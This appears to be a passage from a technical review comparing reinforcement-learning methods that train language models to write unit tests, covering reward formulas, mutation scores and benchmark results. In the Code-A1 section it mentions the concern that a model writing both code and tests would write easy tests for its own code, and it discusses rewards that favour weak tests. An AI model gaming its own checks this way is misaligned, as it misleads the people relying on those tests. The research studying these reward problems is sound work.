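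The first test is valid but gets no reward because it doesn't expose the fault. A simpler reward, given whenever all correct programs pass, would encourage easy tests like this one. When the researchers tried it, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests, compared with 36.5% under CURE's reward.

CURE's reward comes from an analysis of when it works to choose the program that passes the most tests. Let p be the share of generated tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes an incorrect test. The analysis assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. It therefore passes a share p of the tests on average, while a wrong program passes pa + (1 − p)b. The difference is:

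- μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is positive, a correct program will almost certainly rank above a wrong one once there are enough tests, but if μ is negative, adding tests makes the choice worse. The analysis also assumes that the tests are independent.

These are averages over five benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. In the last column, the model chose among 16 of its own programs using 16 of its own tests:

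| Model | Correct tests | Correct programs, first attempt | Correct programs, chosen from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3% → 60.0% | 30.2% → 34.5% | 36.5% → 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.2% → 82.9% | 35.8% → 42.1% | 45.2% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 52.4% → 78.5% | 63.4% → 64.9% | 69.0% → 70.8% |

The tests became much more accurate, but an accurate test doesn't necessarily separate correct programs from incorrect ones. For Qwen3-4B, test accuracy rose by 26 points, while the figure in the last column rose by less than two. That column reflects changes in both the programs and the tests. To isolate the effect of the tests, the researchers used the trained 4B model's tests to choose among programs written by two OpenAI models. This raised the accuracy of the chosen programs by 5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.8 points for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with using each model's own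 tests.

CURE rewards each test on its own, so 16 copies of one good test would each earn the full amount. UTRL scores the whole set, so a second test that exposes the same incorrect programs adds nothing to the discrimination reward. This may be one reason UTRL did better when Lee and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model with each method on the same number of CodeContests problems. When Qwen3-8B wrote the programs, UTRL's tests led to the choice of a correct program on 14.1% of the TACO problems, compared with 9.7% for CURE's. The methods also used different information, reference solutions for UTRL and existing tests for CURE.

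### When programs and tests share an error

In the table above, two programs pass "age 65 pays 5" and only one passes "age 65 pays 10", so agreement among the programs would have been enough to choose between the two conflicting tests. *CoSPlay* (2026) uses such agreement without trusted tests or solutions, but only to improve answers after training. It removes programs that fail every test, replaces the tests with the least support, and revises the programs using the tests with the most support.

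But suppose the second program also has the `age > 65` fault. Two programs then pass the fault-enforcing test and only one passes the correct test, so agreement favours the wrong test. CoSPlay's rule for poorly supported tests would apply to the correct test. In CURE's analysis, a shared error raises b, because wrong programs pass the wrong tests that share their error. With p = 0.4 and a = 0.5, for example, μ is 0.14 when b is 0.1 but −0.16 when b is 0.6.

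This danger is realistic because errors in model-written programs tend to cluster. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's misreading, for example from its code or tests.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, measured the effect by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to read "at most n" as "less than n". They then trained it on tasks it had written itself, each asking for the output of a function from its specification. When the answers came from running the model's own programs, every answer the researchers audited contained the misreading, and after three rounds the model gave the correct reading at most 3% of the time. When the answers came from programs written by a copy without the misreading, the model was correct between 23% and 58% of the time. The experiment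 didn't involve unit tests, but a test writer that gets its expected outputs from its own programs would face the same problem.

CURE's trusted tests can prevent this if they cover the disputed case. With two `age > 65` programs and one correct program, the correct test would get a reward of +2 and the fault-enforcing test −2. But a weak trusted suite can train the model to write fault-enforcing tests. Suite B, for example, accepts the boundary fault. If two programs use `age > 65` and a third charges everyone 5, Suite B labels the first two correct and the third wrong, so "age 65 pays 10" gets +1 and "age 65 pays 5" gets −1.

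### CVeDRL: a reward for branch coverage

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write tests from a problem and a given solution. A test that crashes gets −2, and one that fails on the solution gets between −1 and −2. If the test passes, its reward depends on the share of branches it covers, c:

- coverage reward = (e^(αc) − 1) ÷ (e^α − 1)

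A larger α makes the last few branches more valuable. With α = 2, a test that covers half the branches earns only 27% of the full coverage reward. CVeDRL also increases the reward for passing tests on code that looks complicated, and gives a separate reward for correct syntax.

This reward does not depend on how much the assertions check, and it gives no incentive to test boundaries such as age 65 once a suite covers every branch. The training solutions were meant to be correct, which limits the risk of rewarding fault-enforcing tests, but in use the model reads candidate programs that may be wrong.

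On MBPP+, training raised the share of passing tests from 40.3% to 83.7% and branch coverage from 90.1% to 97.4%. Using the tests to choose among programs written by GPT-4o-mini raised accuracy from 71.3% with random selection to 76.9%, compared with 73.7% for the untrained model's tests. But the researchers didn't measure how much of this gain came from the coverage reward.

The trained model wrote only about three assertions per suite, around half as many as GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues suggest that each extra assertion adds another chance to fail, so the model writes only as many as it needs for coverage. They acknowledge that the tests can filter out wrong programs but are not good at showing that a program is correct, and propose adding mutated code in future work.

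### What the methods measured

Several methods published later in 2026 reward tests for exposing faults. The table compares them with the first three by what the researchers measured:

| Method | Judges correctness by | Redundancy | Mutation score | Human-written bugs | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTRL | reference solution | no | no | no | yes |
| CURE | existing tests | no | no | no | yes |
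| CVeDRL | given solution | number of assertions only | no | no | yes |
| MIST-RL | reference solution | suite length and newly killed mutants | yes | no | yes |
| Code-A1 | reference solution | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ockhamareto | reference solution | suite length and mutants killed per test | yes | yes | no |

UTRL, CURE and CVeDRL thus do not show whether their tests would catch the bugs people write. Their coding results show that the tests help choose between model-written programs, which is a narrower ability.

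MIST-RL, by Zhu and colleagues, rewards a test only for catching mutants that earlier tests missed and penalises tests that catch no new ones. Training CodeRM-8B this way raised its mutation score on HumanEval+ from 45.5% to 74.0% and shortened the average suite from 7.6 tests to 6.1. Without the penalty, suites grew to 14.2 tests with little change in the score. But the better tests helped much less with choosing correct programs. With ten candidates per problem, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 48.8%, a gain of five problems out of 164. With 20 candidates, the gain was two problems.

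*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write code and another to write tests, as UTRL does, but lets the test writer read the program it is trying to break. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that a single model in both roles would write easy tests for its own code. CURE gives a model no incentive to do this because only the dataset's tests determine the coder's reward.

Letting the test writer read the code helped. When the researchers hid it, the 1.5-billion-parameter coder's accuracy on HumanEval+ fell from 72.7% to 68.7%. The gain over ordinary training was smaller. The coder averaged 57.0% over three benchmarks with Code-A1 and 56.2% with the dataset's tests. Models wrote those tests, which come from KodCode, although the paper calls them human-annotated.

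On a tenth of ULT, with five tests per function, training one model in both roles gave higher mutation scores than Code-A1 at all three model sizes. With 7-billion-parameter models, the single model scored 55.6% and Code-A1 scored 53.1%. But Code-A1's tests were more often correct. The single model wrote its tests without seeing the code, so the comparison doesn't show whether collusion would occur.

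Ockhamareto rewards a whole suite mainly for its mutation score and adds a bonus for concise suites. A suite gets the bonus only if no other suite in its group does at least as well with no more tests and is better on one of the two. Training also gives extra credit to the individual tests that first kill the most mutants. Huang and colleagues compared it with MIST-RL using the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, counting at most the first five tests of each suite:

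| Result | Untrained | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULT: mutation score | 14.5% | 31.3% | 49.9% |
| ULT: branch coverage | 20.5% | 45.9% | 62.7% |
| ULT: tests counted per suite | 2.5 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| ULT: tests that pass on the reference | 27.6% | 72.7% | 68.8% |
| CodeContests: wrong human submissions rejected | 11.6% | 32.4% | 44.6% |

Branch coverage rose although the reward gave it no weight, so a model can learn to cover more code while being rewarded for detecting faults. The last row is direct evidence that such training can help catch human mistakes. But on the same contest problems, the reference solution passed only 61.5% of Ockhamareto's tests. The rest would reject correct programs, and someone without a trusted solution would have no simple way to remove them.
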